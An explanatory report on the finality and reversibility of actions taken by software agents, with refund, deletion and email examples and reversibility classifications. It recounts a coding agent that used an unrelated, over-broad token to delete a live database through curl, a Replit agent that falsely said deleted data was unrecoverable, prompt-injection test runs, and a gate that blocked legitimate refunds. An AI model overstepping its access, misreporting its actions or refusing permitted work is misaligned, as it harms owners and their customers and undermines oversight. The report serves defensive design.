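# Execution finality and reversibility of actions taken by automated software agents

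## When an automated action takes effect, becomes final and can be undone

An agent is software that chooses and carries out actions on someone's behalf. A language model controls most current agents. Some of the text it produces takes the form of tool calls, which are requests to other programs to do something, such as issue a refund or list the files in a folder. Many tool calls change nothing important. A consequential action changes money, data, access, infrastructure, obligations or the physical world outside the agent. For these actions, it matters when the change takes effect, when it can no longer be cancelled (its finality), and how fully it can be undone (its reversibility). All three depend more on the system that receives the request than on the agent that sends it.

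An online shop's agent might, within a few seconds, refund a customer 480 euros, delete a storage volume (a virtual disk rented from a cloud provider) that it believes is unused, and email the customer about the refund. If all three actions were mistakes, the owner's ability to undo them would differ. The deleted volume may be recoverable for two days, and the refund may be open to cancellation for a short while. Once the customer has read the email, the owner cannot undo that.

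Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' software made through the AI company's public interface. About 0.8% of the calls, or roughly 8,000, appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of all the calls. These figures are rough because Anthropic's model Claude classified the calls, and the researchers could not tell whether an action such as a financial trade was real or simulated. The sample also dates from around the turn of 2026, when software engineering made up nearly half of the traffic.

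### Actions at machine speed

In April 2026 a real agent made a mistake like the shop's second one. PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms, was using a coding agent in a test environment. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent ran into a problem with credentials, tried to fix it unprompted, and used an access token with far broader permissions than the token's intended purpose required. With that token, the agent deleted the storage volume that held the company's live database in a single call. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds* reports that the deletion took nine seconds.

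The volume belonged to Railway, a cloud provider. Abdelwahab gives Railway's account in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The request came through Railway's API, the interface that programs use instead of the website. Because the request carried a valid token, the API ran the deletion immediately and offered no way to undo it. A person who chose the same command on Railway's dashboard would have had 48 hours to change their mind.

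A record of the event may take much longer than nine seconds to reach a reader. CloudTrail, Amazon's cloud logging service, records the requests that customers' programs make. It delivers those records after about five minutes on average but doesn't guarantee that time, according to documentation quoted in an answer to *Why does CloudTrail take 10-15 minutes to log IAM user ConsoleLogin failures?* on Amazon's help forum. At that average, an agent that makes one call a second will have made about 300 calls before the first appears in the log.

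Deployment scripts, though, have always been able to call Railway's API just as fast. According to Abdelwahab, the difference is that a person who runs a command knows why they are running it, whereas an agent works from an interpretation of its task, which can drift. Nobody had told the PocketOS agent to delete a database. A script's author can take as long as they like to decide beforehand what it should do, while an agent can choose an action and carry it out within the same few seconds.

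### Five facts about one refund

"The agent refunded the customer" could mean that the agent proposed a refund, someone authorised it, a program attempted it, it took effect, or it became final. Evidence that one of these happened does not show that the next one did.

The proposal is only text describing a refund of 480 euros on a particular payment. No money has moved, and the shop can discard the proposal without losing anything.

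Authorisation is consent to the refund, given by a manager or under a standing rule, such as one that refunds under 500 euros need no approval. It differs from authentication, which is checking who sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. *A glossary of terms used in payments and settlement systems*, from the central banks' joint committee on payments (CPMI), has a separate entry for each. At PocketOS, the request passed authentication and the token technically permitted the deletion, but no person had consented to it.

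The attempt begins when the shop's software sends the request. Suppose the shop uses Stripe, a payment company. Stripe creates a refund, and its dashboard may soon show the payment as "Refunded". According to Stripe's *Understanding refund statuses*, this label means that Stripe has initiated the refund, but the money may not have reached the customer. If the shop's Stripe balance does not cover the 480 euros, Stripe holds a card refund as pending until it does.

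The refund takes effect for the customer when the credit reaches her account. According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, this happens roughly five to ten business days after the request, depending on her bank.

It is harder to say when the refund becomes final, because it can still be cancelled or fail after Stripe has started it. The shop can cancel some card refunds for a short period, but only by hand in the dashboard, so an agent that works through the API cannot cancel a refund it made by mistake. A refund can fail if, for example, the customer has closed her account. Her bank may then return the money to Stripe, which adds it back to the shop's balance. This can take up to 30 days. Stripe's status labels do not show when a refund can no longer be cancelled or fail. For refunds by bank transfer, Stripe sets the status to "succeeded" when it expects the money to arrive, and changes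 it again if the bank sends the money back.

Schrock (2026), in *The EMILIA Protocol*, a proposed design for keeping evidence about agents' actions, makes nearly the same distinctions. Software that follows the design needs a separate check and a lasting record to move an action from authorised to invoked, and again from invoked to executed. Schrock also adds an indeterminate state, which the shop will eventually need. If the connection drops just after the refund request goes out, the shop's evidence doesn't show whether the refund happened. The proposal's states end with the outcome, and Schrock leaves finality to the payment provider.

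Confusing effect with finality causes trouble even when no agent is involved. A Railway customer, meirelon, complained in *Detached volumes can't be deleted* that the company's deletion commands reported success but did nothing, since the volume still appeared in the list afterwards. Railway replied that the deletion had taken effect and that the volume was in a 48-hour waiting period before permanent removal. The customer, who had already run the command several times, agreed.

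An agent can also report that an action is final when it can be undone, so its report is weak evidence of finality. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin and told him that nobody could restore it. Replit restored it from saved checkpoints. A Replit spokesperson quoted in IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* said the agent had made the claim up.

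### Transactions, commits and ways of undoing

Much of the vocabulary for undoing actions comes from databases. Gray (1981), in *The Transaction Concept*, traced the central idea to contract law, where two parties negotiate and then make the deal binding, for example with a signature or a handshake. In a computer, a transaction is a group of steps that the system treats as one change, so that either all of them survive or none do. When the shop books the refund, its database has to mark the order as refunded and reduce the day's takings by 480 euros, and doing only one would leave the books wrong. The commit is the moment when the whole group becomes permanent. If something goes wrong before then, the transaction aborts and the database undoes any changes already made.

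That removal is a rollback, which restores the exact earlier state of a system. (People also use the word for restoring a saved copy later, as Replit did.) After the commit, in Gray's model, only a further transaction can change the result. In his example, an employer who has underpaid an employee leaves the first payment in the books and makes a second one for the missing sum. Gray calls this a compensating transaction. Compensation in general means a new action that offsets an earlier one without erasing it. For a long task, designers can prepare one compensation for each step, an arrangement called a saga.

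A refund compensates for a charge but does not fully roll it back. The customer's statement usually shows both the charge and the refund. Stripe keeps its processing fee on the original charge, so the shop is slightly worse off than if it had never made the sale. If the shop issues the refund very soon after the charge, Stripe may process it as a reversal, which is closer to a rollback because the charge drops off the statement and no separate credit appears.

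Rollback also only reverses changes inside the system that performs it. The shop's database can roll back the row marked "refunded" while Stripe still pays out the money. For this reason, Gray put actions that nobody can undo once they have happened into a separate class of "real" actions, and gave the cash dispenser as an example. Sending the email to the customer is also a real action.

### Two meanings of finality

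In payments and databases, an effect is final when nobody can cancel it any more. The CPMI glossary defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional" transfer that occurs at a legally defined moment, so the law helps determine when transfers between banks become final. Elsewhere, finality depends on the system's design. A transaction on Ethereum, a large blockchain, executes before it becomes immutable, and *SoK* (Saraswat and Nag, 2025) puts the delay at about 15 minutes.

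Das (2026) uses "finality" differently in two proposals for internet standards. In *The Missing Protocol Layer for the Agentic Internet* and *Execution Finality for Agentic AI*, "execution finality" means control over whether an action may take effect at all. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that expire after six months, and both come from one independent author, so this is hardly an established term.

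An action can meet either definition without meeting the other. A shop could carefully check its refund before release and still wait weeks for it to become final. The PocketOS deletion went through without a check on that specific action and was immediately final at the API level. From here on, this report uses "finality" in the older sense, to mean that no ordinary procedure of the system concerned can cancel the effect, and calls control over release "execution control".

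The word "ordinary" matters in that definition. Early news reports treated months of PocketOS's data as lost, but Abdelwahab reports that Railway recovered the full database. Railway had to intervene because the API that accepted the deletion gave the customer no way to reverse it. Customers cannot plan on such a rescue, but they can plan on a reversal window, the time during which an ordinary procedure can still cancel or reverse the effect. Railway announced one for the API the following month in *Changelog #0288* (2026). Volume deletions made through the API now wait 48 hours before becoming permanent, as those made on the dashboard already did.

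### Hashes, signatures and the protocols underneath

A cryptographic hash can help establish which action a person approved. It is a short string of fixed length that a program computes from a piece of data. The same data always gives the same hash, but changing 480 euros to 481 gives a completely different one. If the hashing method is sound, nobody can feasibly construct a second message with the same hash as the first. A hash of an action's exact details, called an action digest, can therefore be used to identify that action.

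A digital signature uses a pair of keys. The signer keeps one key private and uses it to compute the signature from the data, usually through the hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this private key produced the signature and that the data has not changed since. Schrock warns against reading a signature as proof that the signed statement is true. For example, a valid signature on "refund 480 euros" does not establish that the shop owes the customer anything.

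The refund request travels over protocols much older than agents, and Das sorts these protocols by the question each one addresses. For the shop, the list is roughly as follows.

- TCP/IP deals with how data gets from the shop's machine to Stripe's.
- TLS, the encryption behind a secure web address, deals with whether the machine at the other end is the right one and whether anyone can read or alter the traffic on the way.
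- HTTP deals with how the shop's software expresses its request and how Stripe's server expresses the response.
- OAuth deals with what access an account's owner has granted to a particular program.
- Logs deal with what happened, and in what order.

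## Find the point at which each action takes effect

Any check on an agent's action, such as a refund or a deletion, must come before the action takes effect. The protocols that carry the agent's request do not mark that moment, so whoever runs the agent has to find it for each action.

Schrock uses the term "effect boundary" for the point after which an action's effect may have occurred, and defines it by what can be concluded from a failed connection. If the shop's network fails while the agent is still composing a refund request, no money has moved. If it fails a second after the request is sent, the refund may have been issued and the outcome is indeterminate. The boundary lies between those two moments, well before the customer receives any money.

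### Tracing one action

The following steps lead from a tool call to its effect boundary and on to the point where the action becomes final.

1. List every system that the request passes, in order, from the tool call to the last thing that changes. Include queues, which are lists of waiting jobs that another program works through later.
2. Go down the list and imagine the connection failing at each system in turn. The effect boundary lies just after the last place where the shop could still be sure that nothing had happened. Usually the request is then about to leave the shop's own machines. If one of the shop's own queues comes earlier and nobody can stop it and look inside, the boundary moves up to the entrance of that queue.
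3. Continue to the first irrecoverable change, meaning the first one that no ordinary procedure can reverse. The action is now final.
4. Note the reversal window between the boundary and that change: its length, who can use it and through which interface.
5. List every other way to produce the same effect, and trace each of those too.

If a deletion runs immediately, there is no window between the boundary and the irrecoverable change. The command's name won't show whether this is the case, but the provider's documentation may. A trial is better. The shop can create a throwaway volume, delete it through each interface and try to recover it.

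### Three definitions and one queued email

Published definitions of the boundary differ most on queues. Suppose the shop's agent finishes its email to the customer at 10:00. At 10:01 the agent's runtime, the program that carries out its tool calls, passes the email to an outside provider to send at 10:15. At 10:15 the provider's relay, a server that forwards mail, sends it to the customer's mail server. Her phone displays it at 10:16.

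*Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that holds back an agent's external actions until it has checked the whole task. The paper defines an action as committed when its effect becomes lasting or visible outside the system, beyond what the runtime can roll back automatically. For external actions, it counts dispatch to a service or an API as the commit. The email therefore commits at 10:01, although nobody has received it and the provider might still accept a cancellation.

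Schrock's definition gives almost the same time. Software that follows the design records an action as invoked once entry to the provider "has begun or may have begun", which here is when the request is sent at 10:01. If the connection drops just then, the shop does not know whether the email is in the provider's queue. Schrock (2026) warns in a companion draft, *Action Evidence Boundary*, that an error at this stage does not prove that nothing took effect. Schrock's wording could also support 10:15, since a customer cannot read the email at 10:05 if the provider is holding it until 10:15. But that argument relies on the provider keeping to its schedule.

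Das uses the term "Finality Sink" for the first boundary at which an action would become externally effective. Different components can fill this role. Das (2026), in *The Missing Execution-Finality Protocol Layer of the Internet*, an earlier version of the same draft, lists API dispatchers, storage writers and physical actuators among them. For outgoing messages, Das names both the email relay and the notification renderer, the software that displays a message. An action can sit in a queue without taking effect, so on this account the email takes effect at 10:15 or even 10:16. Yet Das (2026), in *Tool Selection Is Not Execution*, places the sink for agents at the component that invokes the tool or sends the message. If the tool call hands the email to the provider, the email again takes effect at 10:01.

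The shop should use 10:01 to decide whether it is safe to try again. If that is too early, the shop treats an email as sent when it could still have cancelled it, which does little harm. If it uses 10:15 and that is too late, the customer may get the email twice. The later point is useful for placing a check, because a check at the relay covers every program that sends mail through it, while a check in the agent's runtime covers only that agent.

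Much of the disagreement disappears if the runtime itself holds the email until 10:15 and then passes it on. The email then commits at 10:15 under the *Cordon* definition as well, and Schrock's boundary moves with the commit point.

### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS deletion happened on Friday, 24 April 2026, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The most detailed account from the customer's side is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by Crane, the founder of PocketOS. He wrote it a little over 30 hours after the deletion, when nobody could yet tell him whether the data would be recovered.

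The agent was the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. To get past the credential problem in the test environment, it decided to delete a Railway volume. It looked for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in a file unrelated to the task. It sent the deletion with curl, a general-purpose program for making web requests. The tool call was therefore an ordinary terminal command, and anyone who had listed only the agent's specialised tools would have missed this path to the live data.

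The request contained the token and the volume's ID, but nothing that identified the environment. When Crane later asked the agent why it had made the request, the agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment and had not checked whether the environments shared the volume. A model's later explanation is weak evidence of why it acted, though this one is consistent with the request.

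Crane had created the token to add and remove custom domains, the web addresses of PocketOS's services. It also allowed every other operation on Railway's API, including deleting volumes. Crane writes that Railway gave no warning of this and that every Railway token was in effect a master key. Abdelwahab confirms that this token could access everything in the account, but says that narrower ones existed. A customer could limit a token to one workspace, one project, or one environment within a project.

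These two statements conflict less than they seem to. Abdelwahab describes workspace and project tokens as limiting where a token works, but describes no limit on which operations it can carry out there. A project token made for editing domains might still have deleted that project's volumes. Restricting the token to the test environment should have prevented this deletion, provided the volume belonged only to the live environment.

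Crane alerted Railway's chief executive within ten minutes of the nine-second deletion. If the deletion had gone through the dashboard, he would have had more than 47 hours left to cancel it. But it went through the API, where, as far as any customer could tell, the deletion took effect and became irrecoverable at the same moment.

Crane writes that Railway stored the backups on the same volume as the data. A list of caveats in Railway's documentation included the line "Wiping a volume deletes all backups". In Abdelwahab's slightly different account, the API call also deleted the entries for the backups, which made them look unavailable, while Railway kept separate disaster backups at another site for events such as hardware failure. Abdelwahab does not say which copy Railway eventually used. Either way, one command removed both the data and every recent backup that Crane could restore himself.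 The newest backup he could find was three months old.

Accounts also differ on how much data was recovered. Crane's post describes a restoration from the three-month-old backup, with large gaps, and Techzine reports that PocketOS could not fully recover data from the past few months. Then on 27 April Crane posted that Railway's chief executive had told him the company had recovered the data. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) quotes that message and describes the data as restored "apparently in full", which matches Abdelwahab's account.

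The accounts conflict mostly because Crane's first post describes the weekend before the recovery. Both sides agree that Railway recovered the database. The evidence that it recovered everything is mainly Railway's own statement, which Railway had an interest in making. Crane had already contacted lawyers and had reason to dispute the claim, but his message expressed only relief and a wish to work with Railway on its tools, so the recovery was probably complete.

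It did not undo what happened on the Saturday in between, when customers arrived to collect vehicles and the car rental firms had no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails. A trace that stops at the storage volume leaves out the effect on these firms and customers, which became irreversible within a day.

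### Other paths to the same effect

A customer had the same problem eleven days earlier. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026) reported deleting the wrong volume through Railway's API on 13 April and asked whether any copy survived. A Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window described in the company's volumes documentation applied only to the dashboard. Deletions through the API were immediate and permanent, as the API documentation stated. Someone who read only the volumes page would have thought that a deletion through the API could be undone for two days.

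The clearest sign of a misplaced boundary is a "delete" that has a recovery period through one interface and none through another. The difference can be hard to see from outside. In another post on Railway's blog, Abdelwahab describes a function that deletes a volume either immediately or after a delay, depending on a setting. If the request lacks certain details, such as the user, the function deletes the volume immediately, which is harder to undo.

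People also make the opposite mistake about when an action takes effect. The customer meirelon, who kept repeating deletions that had already worked, later suggested that Railway's success message mention the 48-hour hold. If the message says only "deleted", neither a person nor an agent can tell from it whether the data is gone or still being held.

To find the other paths, the shop can start with the interfaces to its storage volume, which include Railway's dashboard, command-line tool and API, and the server through which AI tools connect to Railway. Das adds some that people tend to overlook, such as an endpoint left over from debugging or an old API version. The PocketOS agent used a path of this kind, which Abdelwahab calls a "legacy endpoint". This endpoint bypassed protections that Railway had already built. Railway had documented that it deleted volumes immediately, but had not yet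 added the 48-hour hold to it.

Different commands can also cause the same loss. Deleting the whole project also deletes the volume. An agent with the database password can empty the tables without deleting the volume, so a delay on volume deletion would not protect the data.

The shop should separately search every file the agent can read for tokens and passwords, and record what each one permits, whatever its intended purpose. This search would have found the problem at PocketOS, where the agent could not delete the live volume until it came across the token.

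Das offers a strict test for whether a check stands at the boundary: "If that component can be skipped, it is not the sink." If Cursor had blocked a tool named "delete volume", for example, the agent could still have used curl, so the block would have failed the test. Schrock likewise accepts that the design controls only the requests that pass through it, and that an administrator, another API or a credential used directly can bypass it. Das and Schrock both leave it to whoever runs the system to find these routes, and Das says that the protocol cannot discover them automatically.

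Nobody can prove that such a list is complete. Taking credentials away is more dependable than adding a check to each path because it also closes paths that nobody thought of. If the refund agent has no Railway token and cannot read a file that contains one, the shop does not need to know every way to delete a Railway volume.

### The shop's three actions

Suppose the shop uses Stripe for payments, Railway for storage and an outside provider for email, and the agent's runtime sends each request as soon as the agent makes it. The trace then looks like this.

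| | Refund of 480 euros | Deletion of the volume | Email to the customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems passed | Runtime, Stripe, card network, customer's bank | Runtime, Railway's API, storage | Runtime, provider's API and queue, relay, customer's mail server |
| Effect boundary | The request leaves for Stripe | The request leaves for Railway | The request leaves for the email provider |
| Reversal window | Short, for some card refunds only, by hand in the dashboard | 48 hours | As long as the provider holds the email, if it allows cancellation |
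| First irrecoverable change | Stripe stops accepting a cancellation; no status label marks the moment | Railway permanently removes the volume | The relay delivers the email |
| Other paths to the same effect | Stripe's dashboard, another API key, a bank transfer | Dashboard, command-line tool, deletion of the project, commands inside the database | Help-desk software, a staff mailbox, an automatic notice from the payment company |

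The effect boundary for all three actions is the point where the request leaves the shop's own systems, so the shop could check all three there. That check would still miss everything in the bottom row, including some entries that are easy to overlook. For example, if the payment company sends its own refund notices, blocking the agent's email won't stop the customer from hearing about a mistaken refund.

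The entries also go out of date, as the one for deletions through the API did when Railway added its 48-hour hold. That change helped customers, but a provider can also shorten a hold or add an interface without one. The shop should repeat the trial with a throwaway volume whenever Railway changes how deletion works or the agent gets a new tool or credential.

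## Sort actions by how far they can be undone, and decide which must wait

The shop's three actions leave very different amounts of time to correct a mistake. The agent would save little work if a manager had to approve every call, but without any approvals the shop could lose its database to one bad deletion. The shop needs a way to sort actions by how well it could recover from them, and a rule for which ones should wait for a person.

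### Five classes

In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five Reversibility Classes and software that assigns one to each tool call before it runs. The criteria and policies in this table are theirs, and the examples apply them to the shop.

| Class | What recovery takes | Suggested policy | Example at the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing, since nothing outside changes | Act alone | Looking up an order |
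| R1, restorable | Putting back the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | Editing an internal note whose old text the shop keeps |
| R2, compensable | A further action, at a known and limited cost, that leaves an acceptable result | Ask, or use a pre-approved budget | Booking a courier who charges a fixed cancellation fee |
| R3, hard to recover | A person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask each time | Refunding 480 euros |
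| R4, irreversible | No recall or compensation is possible | Never act alone | Emailing the customer |

The refund belongs in R3 because only a person can cancel it, and once Stripe stops accepting cancellations, the shop has to ask the customer for the money back.

An action counts as restorable only if a full record of the earlier state exists, the agent already has the authority to write that state back without another person's help, and nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

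How to classify the volume deletion depends on the circumstances. Railway now keeps a deleted volume for 48 hours, which meets the first condition. If only a person at the dashboard can cancel the deletion, it fails the second condition and belongs in R3. If the volume held the live database, the deletion also fails the third, because customers will soon find the shop broken. Before Railway added the 48-hour hold, a deletion through the API was R4.

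The third condition also explains why Waghmare and Sufi put every intended disclosure to outsiders in R4. Even if the shop can delete an email from a server, the customer still knows what she read and may have forwarded it or acted on it, and a backup can't change that. An owner can lower the class of other actions by recording a reason, but can't lower the class of a disclosure.

Under this rule, Waghmare and Sufi don't count a notification that merely accompanies another change, such as the payment company's automatic notice of a refund. They accept that the boundary needs clearer guidance, and a stricter reader would put the refund in R4 too.

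The software classifies each call by its details as well as the tool's name. If a call has several effects, the worst one sets the class, and any call the software does not recognise gets R4. A rule that lowers the class has to identify a narrow, safe form of the call. For example, a rule can't lower the class of every database command that begins with SELECT, the usual word for reading data, because such a command can also run functions that change data.

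An owner can also move some actions into R1 by saving a copy of the affected data first. If the save fails, the action returns to its original class. The software checks that someone has confirmed the copy, but it does not make the copy or restore it. In Waghmare and Sufi's experiments with files, Git and SQLite databases, restoring the old state sometimes erased later work.

They also tested what happens when an agent closes a browser tab containing unsaved text. Reopening the tab restored the contents of a plain text box in Chromium and Firefox but not in Safari, and all three lost text in a richer editor. A single reversibility class for "close tab" would therefore be wrong for some users.

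### Other ways to sort the same actions

*Revisable by Design* (Zhai, Li and Wang, 2026) classes actions as idempotent, reversible, compensable or irreversible to study what happens when a user changes their mind while an agent is working. The paper uses "idempotent" for an action that changes nothing outside the agent. The word usually means that repeating an action has no further effect, so deleting a volume is idempotent in the usual sense even if nobody can restore it.

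They class a sent email as compensable because the sender can follow it with a correction. Waghmare and Sufi would call the same email irreversible. For the shop, the better label depends on what went wrong. A correction largely fixes a wrong delivery date, but it does nothing for a customer whose address the agent sent to a stranger.

Zhai and colleagues also define a reversibility ratio as the share of an agent's available tools that either change nothing or have an exact inverse. If the shop's agent has three tools for looking things up and three for refunds, deletions and emails, its ratio is 0.5. They infer that in a run of n actions, an average of at least (1 − ratio) × n will be costly or impossible to undo, which would be at least 50 out of 100 for the shop. That follows only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. If it looks up 95 orders for every five refunds, its ratio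 is still 0.5, but only five in 100 actions are costly or impossible to undo.

Their main argument holds without the ratio. Once an agent has sent an email or settled a payment, no better planning or stronger model can remove the difficulty of undoing it, though the owner can reduce that difficulty by changing the tools. In tests with simulated tools, they compared several ways of handling a user's change of mind, with 144 runs for each. One method restarted the whole task, and another went back only to the earliest action that conflicted with the new request. The two scored about the same for quality, 3.17 and 3.07 out of 5, but the restart discarded 11.41 completed steps per run and the partial return only 0.78. The researchers had labelled every simulated tool with its class beforehand, so the experiment shows how much correct labels help, but not how to get them.

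*POLAR* (Kang, Cho and colleagues, 2026) describes software that checks whether an agent's proposed change can be reversed before allowing it. A person first records which tools reverse which others, under what conditions and with what loss. When the agent proposes a change, POLAR looks for a sequence of calls that would reverse it. Each step gets a score from 0 to 1. An exact inverse can score 1, a compensation scores less because of losses such as a cancellation fee, and an effect outside the system scores 0. The lowest step score becomes the score for the whole sequence. POLAR refuses the call if it finds no complete sequence or if the score is below 0.80. It never runs the sequence, so even a high-scoring reversal is untested.

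Kang and colleagues tested POLAR on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecoms company, using six language models. It raised the average task score in eight of the 18 combinations of model and company. At the airline, four of the six models improved by 0.11 to 0.18 points. At the retailer, one of the stronger models fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked 150 attempts by that model to process returns, which customers legitimately request.

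Another result suggests that POLAR's search may do no better than a blanket refusal. The airline's records contained no exact inverses, so a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses refused almost every change. That version scored 0.087 points higher than an agent with no gate, while full POLAR scored 0.080 points higher in the same set of tests. The scores measure completed tasks, and nobody checked whether the blocked calls would have done harm.

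The retail losses matter to the shop because its agent exists partly to give refunds. Refunds are hard to reverse, but most are correct. An agent can consider how reversible an action is when deciding whether to ask about it, but being hard to reverse is a poor reason to refuse it outright.

### What a tool's own labels can express

Classifying hundreds of tools by hand takes time, but some tools come with labels from their makers. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard that AI applications use to find and call tools on other programs, known as servers. A server can attach four true-or-false hints about a tool's behaviour, as the MCP project explained in March (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

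- Read-only means that the tool changes nothing. The default is false.
- Destructive means that the tool may delete or overwrite something, where a non-destructive tool only adds. The default is true.
- Idempotent means that repeating the call with the same details has no further effect. The default is false.
- Open-world means that the tool deals with people or systems outside a closed set. The default is true.

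An application that follows the defaults therefore assumes the worst about an unlabelled tool. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (July 2026), keeps the hints optional and requires applications to distrust them unless they come from a trusted server. It also recommends that a person always be able to refuse a call. A Model Context Protocol interest group reviewing the hints still lists the same four and is considering whether servers should also be able to attach labels while a tool runs.

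The hints have no fields for an undo command, who may use it, how long it stays available or what it costs. A refund tool only adds a record, so its maker could honestly label it non-destructive even though a mistaken refund may cost the shop 480 euros. The maker of an email tool could do the same. Railway's deletion tool could have had the same hints before and after the company added the 48-hour hold. Hints also describe the tool rather than each call, so they are the same for a refund of 5 euros and one of 5,000.

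A hint also doesn't restrict what a tool can do. Model Context Protocol warns that a server can mark a tool as read-only and delete files anyway. Applications most often use the hints to decide when to show a confirmation prompt, which is reasonable if the owner trusts the server.

### Testing the classes

Waghmare and Sufi built a registry that classifies 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. It puts 333 tools in R0, 115 in R4 and only 88 in the three classes between. To compare the registry with the hints, they converted the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0. Of the rest, open-world tools became R4, destructive tools R3 and the remaining ones R1. No combination of hints gives R2, because there is no hint for compensation.

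They found usable hints for 481 tools. For 118 of them, the hints gave a different class from the registry, higher for 85 and lower for 33. For an owner who lets R0 and R1 calls run but wants to be asked about the rest, using the hints instead of the registry would change the decision for 61 tools. It would add a question for 41 and let calls to the other 20 run without one. Ten of those 20 are in R4 in the registry but marked read-only in their hints.

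The comparison can't show which is right, because the registry is a draft made with AI help. Sufi reviewed 150 of its entries, mostly by approving batches of AI-proposed ratings. Of the 148 he rated, 75 of his ratings matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. His review can't establish how accurate the registry is, because it is the work of one person, who is also a co-author and saw the AI's suggestions first.

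Sufi agreed with the registry on 28 of 34 R0 tools and 30 of 34 R4 tools, but on only one of 31 R1 tools. He put the other 30 in higher classes, partly because he made different assumptions about who might see the change and who could reverse it. R1 is the only class in which an agent may change something before telling anyone, so an owner should test the restoration before relying on an R1 label.

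Waghmare and Sufi also estimated how a gate based on their classes would have behaved in 2,158 recorded runs of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. In 949 of the runs, the benchmarks' designers had planted malicious instructions in material the agent would read. The gate tracks what the agent has done, and once the agent has read data, it requires confirmation before any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. The researchers compared this gate with a simpler one that distinguishes only between reading and writing.

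The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and in 29 of those the researchers could link the success to a particular action. Their gate would have required confirmation for that action in all 29 runs, and the simpler gate in 18. Across the 1,209 runs without an attack, their gate would have required confirmation 1,904 times and the simpler one 1,895 times.

All 11 extra catches depend on treating a web page fetch as a possible leak. That choice is sensible, since the web address an agent requests can carry data to whoever runs the site. But when the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reading, their gate also caught 18. The result is therefore better evidence for watching web access than for using five classes. It also shows only where the gate would have required approval. No one reviewed the requests, and an inattentive approver might have let some of the attacks through.

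Both gates produce too many questions. Waghmare and Sufi's gate would have produced a question for roughly 22% of the 8,761 calls in the harmless runs. Only 119 of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent succeeded would have finished without one.

Anthropic's much lower figure covers only calls that appeared irreversible, which made up 0.8% of deployed agents' calls. The gate also requires review of actions that are compensable or hard to recover, and its test runs included many changes to bookings and orders. A refund agent is probably more like the agents in those runs than the coding agents that make up much of Anthropic's sample. Even at 0.8%, an agent that makes 1,000 calls a day would take about eight irreversible actions. One person could properly review eight requests a day, but probably not 220.

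### When it pays to ask first

Asking is worthwhile if, on average, it prevents more loss than it causes. Let p be the chance that the proposed action is a mistake. If it is, the owner reverses it in time with probability q and loses only r, such as staff time or an hour offline. Otherwise the owner suffers the full harm H. The average loss from a mistake is therefore q·r + (1 − q)·H.

An approver prevents that cost only when they notice the mistake, which happens with probability d. Asking itself costs c, which includes the approver's time, the delay and the occasional refusal of a correct action. The owner should ask when

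c < p·d·[q·r + (1 − q)·H]

The figures below are illustrative. They assume that a question costs the shop 2 euros, that one action in 100 is wrong, and that an approver is better at spotting a wrong refund than a wrong volume, because a person can learn little from a volume's ID.

| | Refund of 480 euros | Deletion with a 48-hour hold | Deletion without a hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of asking (c) | 2 euros | 2 euros | 2 euros |
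| Chance of a mistake (p) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Share of mistakes caught (d) | 80% | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of reversal in time (q) | 10% | 90% | 0% |
| Cost left after reversal (r) | 5 euros | 500 euros | Does not apply |
| Unreversed harm (H) | 480 euros | 50,000 euros | 50,000 euros |
| Average cost of one mistake | 432.50 euros | 5,450 euros | 50,000 euros |
| Loss prevented by asking | 3.46 euros | 27.25 euros | 250 euros |

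The shop should ask in all three cases. The hold removes about nine tenths of the benefit of asking about a deletion, but the remaining benefit is still well above 2 euros.

A shop can use the same figures to set a standing rule. If everything else about refunds stays the same, asking for approval is worth the cost for refunds above about 277 euros. On these assumptions, a shop that lets its agent refund anything under 500 euros without approval has set the limit too high.

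Asking for approval of the refund costs more than it saves if d, the share of mistakes the approver catches, is below about 46%. People who see too many requests tend to approve them without reading, so unnecessary requests about small refunds also make the necessary ones less useful.

The value of p should depend on the situation as well as the tool. Even if only 1% of the shop's deletions are mistakes overall, a deletion is far more likely to be a mistake if the agent proposes it while trying to fix an unrelated login problem, as the PocketOS agent did.

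The reversibility classes help mainly with q and r, and little with H. Waghmare and Sufi warn that reversibility does not replace a judgement of severity. An email announcing that a parcel has shipped is R4, yet a mistake in it may do almost no harm. If the shop never let its agent send an R4 message alone, a person would have to approve every shipping notice.

### Fixed limits for severe harms

The rule works poorly when a harm is very large and very rare, because nobody knows p well enough. In the case of the deletion without a hold, if one deletion in a million is wrong, asking prevents an average loss of 2.5 cents, and the shop should not ask. If one in 1,000 is wrong, asking prevents an average loss of 25 euros, and the shop clearly should. A record of 1,000 deletions without a mistake can't rule out the higher error rate, because an agent with that rate would produce such a record 37%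 of the time.

An average is also misleading when one loss could close the business, because the minutes saved on many other deletions can't make up for it. Part of the harm may fall on other people, as it did on the rental customers in the PocketOS case, so an owner who counts only their own losses will set H too low.

The agent can also repeat the same mistake many times. If it misreads the refund policy, it may wrongly refund 100 customers 200 euros each. Each refund is below the 277-euro threshold, but together they cost 20,000 euros. An attacker who learns the threshold can deliberately trigger many refunds below it.

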